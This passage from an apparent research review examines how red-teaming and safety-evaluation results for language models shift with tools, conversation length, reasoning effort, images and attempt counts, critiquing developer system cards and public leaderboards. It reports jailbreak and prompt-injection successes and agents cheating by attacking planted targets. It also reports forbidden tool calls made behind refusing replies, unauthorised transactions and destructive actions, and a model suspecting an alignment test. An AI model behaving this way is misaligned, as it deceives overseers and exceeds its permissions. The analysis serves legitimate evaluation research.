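All eight models refused less often when the tools were visible to them, by 6 to 39 points, and less often still when they also had instructions to use them. In total, refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points from plain chat. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools had only a small and inconsistent effect, which suggests that the tools themselves matter.

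However, the scoring rule changed along with the condition. In plain chat, a language model judged whether the reply complied with the request. In the tool conditions, a program checked whether the tested model had called one of the functions needed for the harmful task. This change could account for some of the fall, but scoring alone seems unlikely to explain why the fall ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points across models that all went through the same procedure.

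In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary requests rather than attacks. They told the models that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a larger transfer to get round the limit was forbidden. The test comprised 1,500 runs, and the models had a payment tool in only some of them. Llama never recommended breaking the rules when it had no tool, but with the tool it broke or tried to break them in up to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed.

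The two conditions in that contrast are not fully comparable. A model without a payment tool cannot make a forbidden payment, so the researchers could score only its words in that condition, while they scored its actions in the other. The paper's summary also states that both models complied perfectly without tools, but its results give Mistral a violation rate of 18% for two of the five types of request.

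Cartagena and Teixeira scored both the model's replies and its tool calls in the same run. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused the request in its final reply in 266 runs, but in 211 of these (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden tool call. A judge that read only the replies would have counted all 266 runs as safe. Claude attempted a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where its final reply was a refusal.

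### Modality and language

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared text-only prompts with prompts that combined text and an image. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, split evenly between the two kinds, and each image prompt had a text-only equivalent. Human raters judged how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had written it. The researchers work at Appen, which supplies data for AI development.

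In the second round, with newer models, images made little difference to the attack success rate for three of the four models. The rate was 26.2% for text and 27.4% with images for GPT-5, 33.5% and 35.4% for Qwen Omni, and 19% to 20% in both cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pixtral Large was more vulnerable to text alone, at 60% compared with 50% with images.

The first round, which tested older models, is harder to use because Ford and colleagues write that text prompts were more effective against every model but give higher rates with images for three of the four. The prompts were all single-turn and in US English, and the study did not cover audio or video.

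A search found no 2025 or 2026 study that changed only the language. The closest is the 60-language study by Neuwinger and colleagues, discussed earlier, which also replaced some key terms in each request. Testing language alone may not be enough. Ford and colleagues cite 2025 work by Derner and Batistič suggesting that combining images with languages that have little training data raises attack success substantially.

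### Can one number convert a result?

| Condition | Comparison | Reported change | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction length | Conley and Chang: 15 closed models, one turn or several | Attack success from 35 points lower to 55 points higher | The two sets of attacks differed in more than length |
| Reasoning setting | Conley and Chang: Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off or on | Multi-turn attack success 45 points lower with reasoning on | One model; studies of other models found the opposite effect |
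| Test budget | AISI: several benchmarks, with rising token limits | From no gain on healthcare to about 25% on software tasks | Measures capability, not safeguards |
| Harness (system prompt) | Cartagena and Teixeira: six models, three prompts | Runs with no forbidden call varied by 21 to 57 points | Simulated tools; fewer calls of any kind look like safety |
| Tool access | Rodríguez and colleagues: eight open models, chat or tools | Refusals 15.5 to 84.4 points lower with tools | Scoring rule changed with the condition |
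| Modality | Ford and colleagues: four newer models, text or text with images | Attack success from 10 points lower to 2 points higher with images | Single-turn, US English, still images |
| Language | None that changed language alone | Unknown | The nearest study also changed key terms |

If a red-team test produces no successes, a reader can't estimate the rate under another condition by multiplying the observed rate by a correction factor, because the answer will always be zero. The reader would have to apply the factor to an upper limit on the rate instead. If 600 independent attempts produce no successes, the true rate under the tested conditions is probably below 0.5% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ 600).

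A factor measured on one model would be little help in adjusting another model's result. In Cisco's figures, going from single-turn to multi-turn attacks multiplied the success rate by 9 for GPT-5.4, by 4 for Gemini 3 Pro and by 0.23 for Nova 2 Lite. A single-turn upper limit of 0.5% would become 4.5%, 2% or about 0.1%, depending on which model's factor the reader used.

Multiplying rates can also give impossible answers. Applying Gemini's factor to Nova Lite's single-turn rate of 63.6% gives a multi-turn rate of 258%. Statisticians often avoid this problem by working with odds, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the success rate. The factors still differ between models on that scale. Multi-turn testing multiplied the odds of success by about 15 for Grok with reasoning off, by about 12 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and by about 0.17 for Nova 2 Lite.

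Grok's results suggest that a developer also can't predict the combined effect of several conditions by measuring a factor for each one on its own model and multiplying the factors. In single-turn tests, turning on reasoning multiplied Grok's success rate by 0.70. Applying that factor to its multi-turn rate without reasoning, 88.3%, predicts 62% with reasoning on, but Cisco measured 43.5%. Reasoning reduced the success rate by a larger proportion in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones, so the two conditions have to be tested together.

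Models with similar results in chat can also differ when they are told to use tools, just as models with similar results in English differed after translation. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of harmful requests in chat, but with instructions to use tools, Llama refused 10% and Gemma refused 78%.

The nearest thing to a conversion rule comes from AISI's cyber tests, in which success rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. As a formula,

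success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

where b is the gain per doubling. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens is about 3.3 doublings, so the formula predicts a gain of about 3.3 × b. But AISI also found that the ability to use a larger budget depends on the model, so someone has to measure b for each one. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since no success rate can exceed 100%, and it does not describe tasks such as HealthBench, where performance levels off early.

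For some conditions, a reader can at least predict the direction of the change. All eight models in Rodríguez and colleagues' study refused less when they had tools and instructions to use them, so a test in plain chat probably overstates how often a product with tools will refuse. A capability result from a small token budget is probably too low on tasks where the model can check its own work. For reasoning settings and images, published results differ on the direction of the change, so a reader who has tested only one setting cannot tell whether the other would be safer.

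## What do developers' system cards state, and what do they leave out?

Whether a hospital can use a developer's result depends largely on how fully the system card describes the test. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, from the GPT-4 technical report to the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all nine, only one result included exact counts of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the disclosures included the information about dependence between trials needed to interpret the rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to separate work. The review also predates every 2026 card.

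### An example from 2023

Anthropic published unusually exact numbers in its July 2023 model card for Claude 2. It tested the model on 328 harmful prompts that it had kept out of training. On four of them (1.2%), Claude 2 gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that rate.

However, Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. It counted failures by prompt, so a reader can't work out the exact share of responses that were harmful. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the four failed prompts produced between 4 and 20 bad responses, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. In that case, the published 1.2% is the rate for someone who tries each prompt five times, and the rate for someone who tries once could be as low as a fifth of that.

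The 1,640 responses were also not 1,640 independent trials. On one of the four prompts, Claude 2 went wrong in about half of its sampled responses, far more often than it did overall. Statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with an approximate formula:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number per prompt, and ρ measures how closely responses to the same prompt resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same outcome). With five responses per prompt, the effective sample size is 1,640 if ρ is 0, about 547 if ρ is 0.5, and 328 if ρ is 1. Anthropic didn't report ρ, and Kaur found that almost no developer does.

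The Claude 2 card is more than three years old, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic reports its tests today. However, its counts are more useful than a percentage alone, because readers can calculate a confidence interval from 4 out of 328.

### GPT-5.6: an attack test and an image test

OpenAI's system cards from the second half of 2026 show how one large developer currently describes its tests, but not how Anthropic or Google does. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July as a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training. The attackers could probe the model, adapt to its replies and escalate over several turns, using strategies that OpenAI's red teams had developed.

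OpenAI ran this jailbreak test on the model "without the full set of safeguards we use in production". OpenAI separately lists three layers of defence against cyber misuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection that lets staff disrupt threats later. The jailbreak test mainly measures the trained refusals.

Testing the model alone shows how well its own training resists attacks, which a test of the complete product could hide. If the model gives a harmful answer and a classifier blocks it, a test of the complete product records a successful defence but not the model's failure. Testing the model alone also gives a cautious estimate of how often attacks would succeed against the complete product. The same attacks should succeed no more often against the product than against the model, as long as the other safeguards only block replies and never make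 harmful ones more likely.

The estimate holds only for the same attacks, though. A reader cannot apply it to conversations longer than OpenAI's, or to a product with different tools. The phrase "without the full set" also leaves unclear whether OpenAI switched off every safeguard or only some. If some stayed on, the result is weaker evidence about the model alone.

The image test combined text with a picture in requests that OpenAI's policies disallow. A score of 1.000 means no output was unsafe. Sol scored 0.999 for hate, 0.975 for extremism, 0.989 for self-harm and 0.986 for erotic content. Many chat tests leave out image input. But OpenAI did not publish results for text-only versions of the same requests, so readers cannot tell whether the images made the model more or less safe.

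OpenAI also does not describe the image requests as jailbreaks, and its account of the jailbreak test does not mention images. A hospital whose patients could upload photographs during a long conversation would need to know how the model handles persistent attackers who use images. Neither result covers that combination, and the two together may not predict it, since the Grok figures in the previous section showed that two conditions can have a different combined effect than their separate effects suggest.

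OpenAI states one part of its test budget clearly. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one Nvidia A100 chip for automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many harmful requests. Readers can compare that figure with figures for later releases or with the computing available to an attacker, but they can't convert it into a number of attempts without knowing how much computing each attempt used.

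### Working out a sample size from rounded scores

The GPT-5.6 card also contains results from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which are sets of difficult conversations modelled on real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic and states that the tests ran without system-level safeguards. It gives no sample sizes alongside the scores.

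A reader can sometimes work out a sample size from the scores. In July, the seven models in the table scored 0.925, 0.962, 0.981 or 1.000 for extremism. The table in the August update has scores of 0.906, 0.925 and 0.943. Each score is a whole number of passes out of 53, rounded to three decimal places. For example, 48 out of 53 is 0.906. The extremism set therefore probably has 53 conversations, although a multiple of 53 would also fit the scores.

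If the number is 53, the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Three earlier models, including GPT-5.4, scored 1.000. With no failures in 53 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/53) ≈ 5.5%

A model that failed on one in twenty conversations of this kind would still have about a 7% chance of a perfect score.

A small sample also makes it hard to detect that a model has become less safe. OpenAI's August update to the July card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), compared a new version of Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT. The extremism score fell from 0.943 to 0.906, or from 50 passes to 48 in 53 conversations per model. OpenAI described the two as comparable because it found no statistically significant difference. At that sample size, a standard test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) would have flagged a drop only if the new model had passed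 42 or fewer conversations, a score of 0.79 or lower. Readers need the sample size to see that the test could not have detected a moderate decline.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that were clearly worse. In the July card, gore scores fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for Sol, 0.600 for Terra and 0.585 for Luna, and OpenAI points out the decline in the text. In August, OpenAI reported that the new Sol did worse than its predecessor on gore and sexual content, and it named an additional safeguard for sexual content.

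Some details of these benchmarks appear only in older cards. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explained that the production set covered several languages, its conversations had many turns, and language models graded the replies. In the July and August cards for GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions neither the languages nor the number of turns. The GPT-5 description may no longer apply, because OpenAI warns in the newer cards that its datasets and graders evolve over time.

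### The August update: safety at low effort, capability at high effort

The August update gave ChatGPT's paying users a slider for Sol's reasoning effort. OpenAI states that it ran all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting in the product, because most use happens there, and its capability assessments at the highest, to find an upper bound on what the models can do.

Testing at the lowest setting makes sense for learning how Sol behaves in everyday chat, since results at a rarely used setting could be misleading. Whether Sol could help with a dangerous task is better tested at the highest setting, because if it fails at maximum effort, it will probably fail at lower effort too. However, the earlier results on harnesses and token budgets show that a better setup could still improve Sol's best performance.

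However, the two results don't combine into a single safety claim. The people most likely to extract dangerous help are those who move the slider to maximum and then try to get past Sol's refusals. The August capability tests cover that setting but don't measure how readily Sol refuses, while the safety tests measure refusals at the lowest setting. Published studies disagree about whether reasoning makes a model safer, so a reader can't assume that Sol refuses at least as often when it reasons more. OpenAI could check by running the same jailbreak test at both ends of the slider.

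In July, OpenAI promised in the introduction to the original card that it would show curves of how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of single scores. Those curves would directly answer the question about the slider. But the July tables for images and for the production benchmarks have only one score per model, with no effort level beside it.

Readers also have to check which Sol a result describes. The July version stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and in ChatGPT Work, while ChatGPT received the August version. OpenAI labels each version by its month of release to keep them apart. The difference could matter a good deal:

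| Image test, share of outputs not unsafe | Sol (July) | Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Extremism | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| Self-harm | 0.989 | 0.923 |
| Erotic content | 0.986 | 0.986 |

For self-harm, the share of unsafe outputs is seven times as high in the August card (7.7%) as in the July one (1.1%). The new model may be less safe with images, or the low reasoning setting may explain the difference. OpenAI may also have changed the test or the grader between the two cards, and it generally advises against comparing scores across cards. A developer who builds on one version should therefore not quote the other's score.

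### Attempts, graders and the worst case

The August card gives a fuller account of how OpenAI scores its multi-turn jailbreak test. The headline number is the "worst-case defender success rate". OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra defines the model as succeeding only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts allowed. The score is therefore the share of goals on which no attempt succeeds, and it falls as n grows. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would resist all of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. Reporting the worst case is demanding and useful, because a real attacker needs only one success.

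Grader errors build up in the same way. OpenAI notes that at high budgets both the model and the grader have to work reliably on every attempt, and it expects results to vary more as a result. Suppose that a model never gives harmful help, but the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of its conversations. After 100 attempts, the measured survival rate would be only about 61%. Missed successes raise the measured rate instead. If 1% of attempts succeed and the grader catches six in ten of them, the measured survival rate after 100 attempts is about 55%, while the true rate is about 37%. The August description gives no error rate for the grader, so a reader can't correct for either problem.

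OpenAI calls the August results "directional rather than definitive" and says it is still changing the test. Readers should therefore not treat a small difference between two models as settled, and a hospital should not treat the result as a guarantee.

### GPT-6 Astra and "longer trajectories"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and has revised its system card several times since. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), including changes up to 29 September, separates two kinds of jailbreak test and states that the production safeguards were off for both. This is clearer than the wording for GPT-5.6.

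The first test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cyberattacks, written by language models trained to attack earlier GPT models. OpenAI explains that this puts those earlier models at a disadvantage. The effect could be large. Suppose that two equally safe models each fail on a different random 10% of prompts. If testers keep only the prompts that worked on the older model, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 90%. OpenAI does not say that it kept only successful prompts, so the real effect may be much smaller. Still, Astra's own refusal rate is easier to interpret than its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

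OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to create training data, to check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. The card also gives 95% confidence intervals, from which a reader can estimate the number of prompts. For example, a refusal rate of 95% with an interval of 93% to 97% would imply roughly 460 independent prompts. Few other results in OpenAI's recent cards allow such an estimate.

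The second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI held these attackers out of training as well and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI calls "promising evidence" that the model's robustness generalises. That reading is reasonable because the attackers were unfamiliar to Astra and could respond to what it said. The claim would be stronger if readers knew how the two groups of attackers differed.

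OpenAI makes a broader claim in the card's opening summary, which it also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). It writes that Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, reasoning and actions in one run. OpenAI bases the claim on offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing.

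Neither the summary nor the card's account of its jailbreak tests gives the length of these trajectories in turns, tokens or hours. The multi-turn results vary with the attacker's budget, but that budget counts attempts, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts of five turns each has a large budget without ever holding a long conversation. A reader therefore can't tell whether "longer" means ten turns instead of one or several hundred instead of fifty, or whether it refers to conversations with people or to long tasks in which the model uses tools.

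The missing conversation lengths matter because OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions. The claim about Astra may well be true, and OpenAI presumably has the figures. Unless it publishes them, someone building a support assistant that talks to customers for eighty turns cannot tell whether the tests went that far.

### Five tests compared

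The table classifies the written descriptions of five tests in the July, August and September cards. "Partly" means OpenAI gives some of the information, for example that an attack had several turns but not the maximum number. "Not found" means the description omits the information, which may still appear in a chart or elsewhere in the card.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 image test (card of 9 July) | GPT-5.6 multi-turn jailbreaks (update of 6 August) | Astra fixed jailbreak prompts (card as of 29 September) | Astra multi-turn jailbreaks (same card) | Astra indirect prompt injection (same card) |
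|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | Not found | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not found |
| Modality | Stated | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Languages | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Tools | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| Reasoning setting | Not found | Stated | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Safeguard configuration | Partly | Partly | Stated | Stated | Not found |
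| Attempts | Not found | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly |
| Sample size | Not found | Not found | Partly | Not found | Not found |
| Scoring rule | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

OpenAI is most consistent about scoring, followed by safeguards. It always explains in general terms what counts as a good result, such as a reply that could not meaningfully help someone cause harm. None of the five descriptions includes the grader's accuracy, so none is rated "stated" for the scoring rule. All five also omit languages, even though refusal rates in the 60-language study fell sharply for some models after translation.

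Some of the gaps would take only a few words to fill. OpenAI's staff must know which reasoning setting they used and how many prompts they sent. Outsiders cannot safely assume that the tests used only English text, though a team that tested only English text might think it unnecessary to state the languages or the modality.

### What a near-perfect prompt-injection score means

The last column of the table concerns prompt injection, an attack that places instructions where a model will treat them as commands. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. In August, the new Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's test of known injection attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. GPT-5.3 Instant, an older model, had already scored 0.998 on the same test.

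When nearly every model passes a test, another pass hardly changes the odds that a model is unsafe. OpenAI evidently reached a similar view. Four weeks later, it dropped the connector test from the Astra card because recent models had saturated it.

The replacement test uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On indirect attacks, the defender's success rate rose from 96.23%, apparently for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79% for Astra. If the first figure is Sol's, then Sol failed in about 4% of cases on the harder test after a perfect or near-perfect score on the old one.

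Astra's 99.79% is an average per query, unlike the worst-case rate in the jailbreak test. The remaining 0.21% is about two successes in every 1,000 attacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15 tries and about a 19% chance in 100. An agent that reads thousands of web pages could meet many such attacks even if no one targeted it specifically. The card also includes a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and states the number of attacks and tries.

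### Clean results with their limits attached

The clearest scope statements in the Astra card accompany tests of whether the model stays within its permissions. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and also planted an easier target in the surrounding test software. Attacking that target would be cheating. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise legitimately 1.3% of the time.

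OpenAI then explains the limits of the zero result. The models ran without cyber safeguards, OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest exercises, and the test involved only two planted targets. OpenAI concludes that the result provides limited evidence about other tasks and does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. It also discloses that Astra's training penalised cheating in other tasks, but that no training environment targeted this test. The description covers the reasoning setting, the safeguard configuration, the kind of task and the relation to training. Its main omission is the number of runs, which readers need to put an upper limit on the true rate.

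OpenAI added part of this account on 9 September, six days after publishing the card, when it revised the alignment section to clarify how its tests relate to training and to expand on their limitations. The card's public change log records that edit and several later ones, including a correction to health scores that a misconfigured test had affected. Anyone who quotes the card should give the date of the edition, since a copy saved on 3 September has an earlier version of the alignment section.

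OpenAI also reports one set of results under two configurations. It tested how often models caused unintended outcomes in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. It ran the tests first without and then with its confirmation policy, which tells a model when to ask the user for approval and is on by default for users.

| Unintended outcomes | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
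|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two columns for each model give a business that removes or rewrites the default policy a rough idea of what it might lose. With Sol, the overall rate more than doubles without the policy. With Astra it hardly changes, and the policy made no clear difference to leaked data. Sol also has a clean result for destructive actions with the policy but a 2.9% failure rate without it, which is why the safeguard configuration belongs next to the result. The jailbreak section has no equivalent comparison. It covers the model only without its production safeguards, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards add.

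### Results for related and later models

Many people who read about GPT-6 Astra use another model from the same generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers two of these, both smaller than Astra. Paying ChatGPT users received Sol and free users received Luna, according to a Chinese press article by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The same article gives scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna on indirect prompt injection.

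If OpenAI used the same attacks as in its September test, they succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, 2.87% against Sol (about 14 times as often) and 4.20% against Luna (20 times as often). OpenAI publishes the scores separately, but a reader who applied Astra's 99.79% to "GPT-6" as a whole would greatly overstate the protection that most ChatGPT users have. The number of documents also makes it harder to match scores to models. By late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed separate addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and a further update to Luna, and a card for GPT-6 Cyber.

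A newer model is not always more robust, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers new versions of Astra and Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the regressions, but because of them, nobody should apply the September jailbreak results to GPT-6.2 without a new test.

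Adjusting a refusal boundary is also different from restoring resistance to attack. A model that refuses a wider range of requests will answer fewer of an attacker's requests directly, but the same techniques may still get past its refusals. To judge how well the adjustment worked, a reader would need attack success rates before and after it, and the rate at which the model now refuses harmless requests.

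OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports tests in which attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning from a model's earlier answer, reasoning that someone could use to train a copy of the model. The average attack success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated ones. Because OpenAI states both configurations, a reader can see that the model and the safeguards changed together. A customer who used GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards therefore could not count on the 0.2% rate. Testing the new model with the old safeguards would show how much of the improvement came from each change.

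## What do outside evaluators and public leaderboards state?

Outside evaluators can test under conditions that a developer did not choose, and they can run the same test on several developers' models. But they often depend on the developer for access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine outside testing groups for one company, including the UK and US government institutes. The groups could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text. The company also published its own summary of the groups' main findings.

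### Experts with special access

AISI, the UK institute that produced the token-budget results, also tests safeguards. OpenAI reports that AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak when they evaluated GPT-5.5. The jailbreak produced forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI supplied, and it also worked when the model acted as an agent over several turns.

AISI's expert testers beat the safeguards they tested using a harness they built for the attack, so the result is weak evidence about what a casual user could do. OpenAI supplied the requests, and others might have been easier or harder to get answered. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of requests, the hours the testers worked or the exact safeguard configuration, so readers can't tell how much effort the attack took.

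OpenAI argues that if the testers had tried only simpler prompting, their result could have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompting. It also warns that testers with a much larger budget than a real attacker can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. The team found two security flaws but at first thought that the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections, and the full attack worked about half the time. If the team had stopped earlier,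 it might have reported the two flaws as harmless.

An evaluator who can read a model's reasoning may find grounds to doubt a clean result that are not visible in the scores. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by telling it that high scores might lead to the removal of some abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. But in the model's reasoning, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples.

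### Investigators posing as ordinary users

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to obtain plans for terrorist attacks, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. All four chatbots refused at first. The investigators then used jailbreaks, and each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours. A tester who stopped at the first refusal would have reported only that all four chatbots refused.

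The scoring was unusually strong for the two plans that involved explosives, because the investigators showed the instructions to a bomb squad commander, who confirmed that the device would work. That confirmation is stronger evidence than a language-model judge's score.

However, readers can't tell from GAO's results which chatbot is safer. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, GAO chose two scenarios, randomly assigned two chatbots to each, and withheld which company's product gave which plan. The tested versions included "the GPT-5 series", a label that covers several models. Developers had released newer models by the time GAO published its report in November. The test is good evidence that people could get past the safeguards on popular consumer products that spring, but a hospital choosing a supplier in December would learn little from it about how those products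 differ.

### What "within one attempt" leaves open

Public leaderboards are designed to show such differences. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models from many developers. Two of its benchmarks test safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Each combines results from single-turn and multi-turn attacks into one score, the chance that the safeguards break in one attempt.

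A persistent attacker makes more than one attempt. If the published score p is an average across harmful goals, and an attacker makes K attempts at one of those goals without learning between them, then

p ≤ chance of at least one break ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^K

The upper limit applies when every goal is equally easy to break and the attempts are independent. The lower limit applies when a few goals break every time and the rest never do, because repeating an attempt then makes no difference. The table shows the upper limits for three models on the chemical benchmark.

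| Model | Published chance, one attempt | Upper limit, 10 attempts | Upper limit, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

Astra's published 1.4% is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 1.4% to 76% after 100 attempts, and an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 76%. The true figures are probably above the lower limits. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

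Gray Swan uses a different budget for prompt injection, where the score is the chance that an attacker compromises the model within 15 attacks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 2.3%, the same number as GPT-6.2 Sol's score for chemical misuse. If the 15 attacks were independent, Argon's score would correspond to a success rate of about 0.16% per attack. Listing the two scores without their budgets would make very different results look the same.

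Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) reports that the International AI Safety Report put the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers have ten attempts. If attempts were independent, the rate would be about 65% within 15. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate was far lower than that for Argon and higher, at 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, though the attacks were probably different.

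The word "attempt" also changes meaning within the tracker. In Gray Swan's Arena, a series of public red-teaming competitions, an attempt is one user message. Someone who needs ten messages to break a model therefore contributes one break in ten attempts, although most people would say the attack succeeded. An attempt on the misuse benchmarks presumably covers a longer exchange, since those benchmarks include multi-turn attacks.

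The Arena figures also show how poorly a per-message average can describe individual attackers. Gray Swan counted 4,508 testers, who sent 5.7 million messages, or about 1,260 each on average, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Only 1,179 testers (26%) ever broke a model, with an average of 133 breaks each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 1,260 messages would have broken one. Many of the unsuccessful testers may have given up after a few messages, and the successful ones were probably more skilled or reused what worked. A developer worried about skilled attackers would learn more from the best testers' results than from the overall 2.8%.

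### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, ranks safeguards by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyber. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four models under identical conditions.

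The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the results of attacks that FAR.AI built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Software combined the techniques at random for 1,000 attacks on each model, and experts guided the construction of another 500.

| Result | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
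| Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | $58 | $278 | More than $14,200 |
| Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. But FAR.AI's headline prices assume an attacker who makes little effort, so an expert could probably break either model for less.

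Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had zero universal jailbreaks under FAR.AI's definition, which would not count an attack that worked on 70% of the harmful requests in a domain. Both models could therefore have answered many individual harmful requests and still scored zero, so the count cannot show that they "did not fail once", as the press release claims.

The number of attacks also limits the result. With no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks, the 95% upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks is about 0.3% for attacks of the kind FAR.AI's software makes. That limit does not cover techniques outside the toolkit, which FAR.AI acknowledges, calling the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

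### One index with two safeguard configurations

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It covered 56 models at launch.

Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own interfaces. It ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers. It chose this setup to simulate how a motivated attacker could use each model. Leaving out the classifiers is reasonable, since someone who downloads a model for a harmful purpose has no reason to add a filter. But a closed model's score may partly reflect the developer's filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects only the model.

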